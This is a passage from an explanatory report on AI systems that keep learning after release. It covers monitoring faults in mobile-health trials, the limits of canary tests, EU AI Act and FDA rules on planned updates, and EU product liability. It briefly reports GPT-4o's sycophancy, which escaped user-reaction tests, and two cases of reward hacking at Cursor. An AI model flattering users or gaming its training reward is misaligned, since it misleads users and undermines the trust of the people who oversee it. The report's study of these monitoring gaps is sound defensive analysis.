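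The fallbacks didn't cover every failure. Early in the trial, staff noticed on their dashboard that few participants had any messages scheduled. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain that the central software hadn't waited long enough for the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. The saved schedules probably couldn't help, because the blank ones had replaced them. Engineers fixed the fault the next business day. Another engineering fault made the data from seven participants unusable.

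A related trial, MiWaves, used a learning algorithm that updated daily to decide when to message 122 young adults who wanted help to use less cannabis or were open to it. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm still counted them as active. As a result, one participant got the decision meant for another. Later, a server ran out of memory during an update, so the algorithm kept its previous policy until the next day. When the algorithm couldn't make a decision, participants had a 50% chance of getting a message.

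Choosing at random is a reasonable fallback when the choice is whether to send a message about brushing. It would be a bad fallback for the router assistant if the options were a restart and a factory reset, so that assistant should return to its baseline policy instead.

The alarms in both trials were mainly for technical faults. Staff also checked whether anyone was getting too many or too few messages and never found a case. The researchers' definition of a learning failure covers problems such as malformed data but not a policy that has learned the wrong lesson. They tested only after the Oralytics trial whether the algorithm had really learned when messages helped. It had in some situations, but its apparent learning about people who had been brushing poorly and hadn't opened the app was probably due to chance.

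Neither trial had a frozen comparison group, so the results can't show whether learning left anyone worse off. HeartSteps has a similar gap. Its algorithm uses information such as the time of day, recent activity and the weather to set the chance of sending a suggestion, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026). *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early results for eight people. In the half hour after each decision, seven walked more than in their first week, when they got no suggestions, and one took 38 fewer steps. The algorithm may have caused that drop, or the person may just have had a busier month.

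### Harms that pass the canary test

Some harms take longer to appear than the test lasts. If the faulty checkpoint causes failures that customers notice only two weeks later, the company sees nothing wrong after two days at 1% of traffic and releases it to everyone. By the end of the second week, the checkpoint has caused 40 + 12 × 2,000 = 24,040 extra failures. *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from the data-software company Snowflake, describes the same problem for a model that predicts whether customers will leave within 90 days. It suggests watching for sudden changes in the model's inputs and outputs in the meantime. If the assistant starts recommending factory resets twice as often, staff can investigate that day, although the change might be an improvement.

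Problems in small groups are also easy to miss. If owners of refurbished routers make up 1% of customers, the new checkpoint serves only about 100 of them a day during the canary test. If their failure rate triples and nobody else's changes, the overall rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.102%. By the rule of three, a day with no failures in this group rules out only failure rates above about 3%. The sequential test described earlier would need about 26 days to detect the problem from this group's results alone. If the company watched 20 such groups and wanted to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, it would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 400, which would nearly double the wait. Testing the checkpoint on more owners of refurbished routers would shorten the wait but expose more of them to a possible fault.

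A canary test based on users' reactions can't detect a harm that users like at first, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, but staff might find it by reviewing a random sample of chats.

### When every update passes

A system can get much worse through a series of updates that each look harmless. Lindon and colleagues mention this concern about ordinary software, where small slowdowns can add up. Their method lets developers end a test once they are confident that any difference is below a chosen tolerance. This is sensible for a single release but riskier over hundreds of them, because declines too small to exceed the tolerance can accumulate.

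Suppose the router company releases an update every day and accepts any update that raises the rate of serious failures by up to 0.01 percentage points. If every update raises it by the full amount, the rate goes from 0.1% to 0.4% in 30 days, or 3,000 extra failures a day. Setting the tolerance to zero wouldn't solve the problem, because the canary test couldn't detect such a small change in time. To tell 0.11% from 0.10%, the sequential test would need about 620,000 interactions, which would take two months at 1% of traffic.

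The company can detect the total change by comparing the live system with a fixed earlier version as well as with yesterday's. After ten updates, the live failure rate would be 0.2%, or about 20 failures in 10,000 interactions a day. The fixed version would have about ten failures in the same number of interactions. Within a few days, the company could be fairly sure that the difference wasn't chance. When the company replaces an outdated fixed version, it should add the increase in the failure rate measured so far to later results.

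Frequent releases also produce more false alarms. A company that releases a version every five hours makes about 1,750 releases a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff could see nearly 90 a year and might start to ignore them. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but delay the detection of real faults.

### What operators publish

Since 2025, companies have described their methods in more detail than their failure rates. Cursor has described its training cycles and two cases of reward hacking, OpenAI has described the GPT-4o release and rollback, and Meta's researchers have described 15 versions of their character chatbot.

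Cursor's posts don't give the number of checkpoints that failed its tests, the number it withdrew after release or the time it took to notice a fault. OpenAI's account gives the dates but not the number of people the update harmed. In 2022, Netflix engineers left the values off the axes of several charts for confidentiality. The Oralytics researchers, by contrast, listed each technical failure with its date, the number of people affected and the fallback used.

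Without such records, outsiders can't work out how much harm a bad update caused. For GPT-4o, they know roughly how long the update was in use and how many people used ChatGPT each week. They would also need to know how often the new and old versions each gave harmful answers.

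## What does the law require of a system that keeps learning?

Regulators usually assess a product before it goes on sale, and their approval applies to the version they assessed, but a system that keeps learning soon differs from that version.

The EU and the US take a similar approach to some systems. The developer describes in advance how the system may change, and the approval covers changes that stay within that description. This is a compromise. Requiring a new approval for every update would be impractical for a company that releases a new version every few hours, but a first approval that covered every later version would provide little information about the system people use.

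### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a think tank called the Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes two kinds:

- systems for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure
- systems that are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess

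These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were late. According to the National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

The router company's assistant would probably never be high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, which now excludes systems meant only for user assistance, convenience or better performance. Most film recommenders and programming assistants probably fall outside the high-risk rules too.

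### Feedback loops and changes planned in advance

Suppose a retailer uses a system to rank job applicants, and the system learns from how well the people it recommended do in the job. If it starts by ranking women too low, the retailer hires few women, and the system gets little data that could correct its mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this kind of feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives.

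Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also mitigate any loops that remain. The article sets no numerical limit on acceptable bias. In hiring, one way to break the loop is to interview some applicants whom the system ranks low, but higher-ranked applicants could lose interviews as a result.

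Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which means a change of purpose or an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the Act. But according to the Commission's page *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the developer had already determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

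For example, the ranking system's developer might plan to retrain it every month on recent applications and to keep the gap between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women below two percentage points. Retraining that widened the gap from 1.0 to 1.5 points would stay within the plan. A gap of five points would exceed the plan's limit, and the developer might need a new assessment.

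The exception gives developers a reason to describe their plans broadly. CERRE notes that developers can choose strategically how much the first assessment covers, and it wants regulators to publish clearer criteria and examples. It also recognises that many small updates could add up to a substantial change, as when each update slightly raises the router assistant's failure rate, and suggests that regulators consider periodic reviews of the total change, weighed against the extra cost to companies. CERRE's analysis had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules on updates, although CERRE says its work is independent.

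Assessing one system at a time can also miss harm. In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

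### Testing on the public and monitoring after sale

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems if the developer has a testing plan, registers the test, accepts official oversight and gets participants' informed consent, as detailed in Article 61.

These rules suit a temporary trial better than a system that explores for as long as it runs. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing to gather data and check that the system complies. CERRE considers it unclear whether the Act would treat an A/B test inside a product already on sale as research on a new version or as the release of a modified system. CERRE finds no equivalent route for systems that aren't high-risk, so Article 60 doesn't settle the ethical question of whether the router company should ask customers before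 experimenting on them.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Recital 155, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, gives risks from continued learning as a reason, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. A small rise in wrong answers wouldn't qualify by itself, although it could harm many people before anyone noticed.

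### Planned updates to medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a *predetermined change control plan* in their application to sell an AI-enabled medical device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
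- an assessment of their effects

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also covers labelling, quality control and the changes that still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain its X-ray fracture detector every three months on images from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of fractures, with 95% confidence, on a separate set of test images. If a new version finds 930 of 1,000 fractures, its rate is 93%, give or take 1.6 points, so it passes.

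But if the current version finds 950 of the same 1,000, the update misses 20 more fractures and still passes. The plan could prevent this by also comparing each update with the current version and the first one. It would also need to limit false alarms, since a device that reported a fracture on every image would find all the real ones.

The FDA published a draft of this guidance in April 2023, a final version in December 2024 and another in August 2025. The recommendations aren't binding. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, proposes a similar policy for medical devices more generally.

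Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. Such devices don't necessarily learn from every patient, and the FDA's summary of the guidance doesn't report how many devices have plans or whether any authorised device learns continuously. The plans fit scheduled updates best, because the manufacturer can finish testing one version before starting on the next. A device that changed after every patient would need automated testing, and no version would serve enough patients to provide much evidence about rare harms.

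### When learned behaviour makes a product defective

The AI Act and the FDA's plans are meant to prevent harm, while product liability law determines who compensates the victims. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither the old law nor the new one, and a correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

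Under the European Union's directive, victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

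Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They can't do so if the defect comes from software under their control, which includes any software they are able to supply updates for. If the router assistant starts recommending a dangerous repair in April, the company can't defend itself by showing that January's version was safe.

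A victim also doesn't have to prove that learning caused the defect. A dangerous instruction counts as a defect whether it was in the first version or came from an update. Under the directive, however, a product isn't defective solely because a better version exists. A customer would have to show that April's version of the assistant was unsafe, not just that January's would have given her better advice.

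A victim may find it difficult to prove her case if the version of the system that served her no longer exists. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. They must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions more easily if it has kept its old checkpoints and a record of which customers each one served.

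The manufacturer has another defence if scientific knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. A company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen forgetting or reward hacking in general, but it might argue that a particular fault was undiscoverable.

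### Unsettled questions for chatbots and old products

The directive treats software as a product even when a company supplies it over the internet, but it doesn't treat information as one. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, therefore doubts that the directive clearly covers a stand-alone chatbot that gives harmful medical advice. The router company could similarly argue that its assistant only gave information. A customer would have a stronger case if the assistant had reset her router itself, because the software's action would then have caused the damage.

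Many recommenders learn constantly without generating anything, while most chatbots have frozen weights. This conflicts with Izquierdo Grau's further view that the rule on continued learning should apply only to generative AI because other systems don't change after release.

Compensation claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed limit suits a changing product poorly, but he accepts that ten years may be enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly. A substantial modification restarts the period, and according to the recitals, continuous learning can cause one. But the directive uses product safety law's definition of "substantial" where one exists, so the period probably doesn't restart if a high-risk system changes only in ways its developer planned under Article 43(4).

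### Should the developer, the deployer or the user pay?

Suppose the router company rents a language model from a developer, deploys it as an assistant, and trains it on customers' reactions in chats. If the assistant learns to recommend a repair that injures someone, the developer, the company, and the customers have all contributed to the injury.

In an October 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal proposes that developers be required to build safeguards that survive later training, but not be liable for what happens next if they have done all that could be expected of them. Deployers would be liable for any resulting harm, whatever precautions they took. He compares this to electricity, where the supplier is responsible up to the meter and the household is responsible for its own wiring and appliances.

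Holding the deployer strictly liable makes sense when the deployer controls the learning. If a hospital downloads a model and trains it on its own records, the developer may not know what the model has learned and may have no way to correct it. Strict liability would also give the hospital a strong reason to test updates or leave learning switched off.

The comparison is weaker when the developer runs the learning system. The developer may store the changing weights, choose the training method and release the updates, which the router company might not even be able to inspect. An electricity company has no similar control over a household's appliances. Even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, and the remedies tested so far can fail or make it refuse ordinary requests, so a developer could do everything reasonable and still supply a model that becomes dangerous in normal use.

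Izquierdo Grau would keep the manufacturer liable while it controls the product, because it can correct the data, improve the algorithm and release repairs. The directive mostly follows this principle. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, which resembles the proposal in Mint. But if the manufacturer authorises the modification, the product remains under its control. A developer that invites customers to train its model may therefore remain liable for what the model learns.

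The directive also lets a victim claim the full amount from any of the businesses liable for the same damage, so she doesn't have to work out whether the original model or the later training caused it. The businesses can then divide the cost among themselves. This is better for victims than strictly dividing liability between developer and deployer, especially if the deployer is a small company that can't pay. But developers may charge careful customers more to cover the mistakes of careless ones, or may stop offering models that learn.

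Holding the users who taught the system liable would rarely be practical, because thousands of people may have contributed to one update, most of them in good faith. Fraudsters do mean to cause harm, but they may be impossible to find. Under the directive, their involvement doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim of a defective product. The victim's own fault can reduce that amount, but the manufacturer can't exclude its liability through its terms of service.

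### Harms these rules leave out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves. The table applies the EU rules to some harms that learning can cause, assuming the product went on sale after 8 December 2026.

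| Harm | AI Act's high-risk duties | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer gets a worse film recommendation during exploration | Probably don't apply | No compensation, because there is no injury or damage |
| A customer loses a refund after learning the wrong return limit from the assistant | Probably don't apply | No compensation for a purely financial loss |
| A customer spends an evening restoring settings after a factory reset | Probably don't apply | Probably none, unless the lost data cost her money |
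| A repair cuts off a medical alarm and the customer dies | Probably don't apply to a support assistant | Compensation if a defect caused the death, but the company may argue that it supplied only information |
| A recruitment system learns to rank women too low | Apply from December 2027 | No compensation for discrimination alone |

The directive's test for products is safety, not performance. Victims may still have claims under contract, consumer, privacy or discrimination law, but those laws may not help someone whose product worked but was worse than it would have been without learning.

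Exploration often causes this kind of harm. In the earlier example with instructions A and B, exploration leaves about 31 more customers in a million unable to reconnect. None of the 31 can tell that they would have succeeded with the other instructions, and each may lose only a few minutes. The company can estimate the total from its logs, but neither the AI Act's high-risk rules nor the directive would normally require it to inform or compensate these customers.
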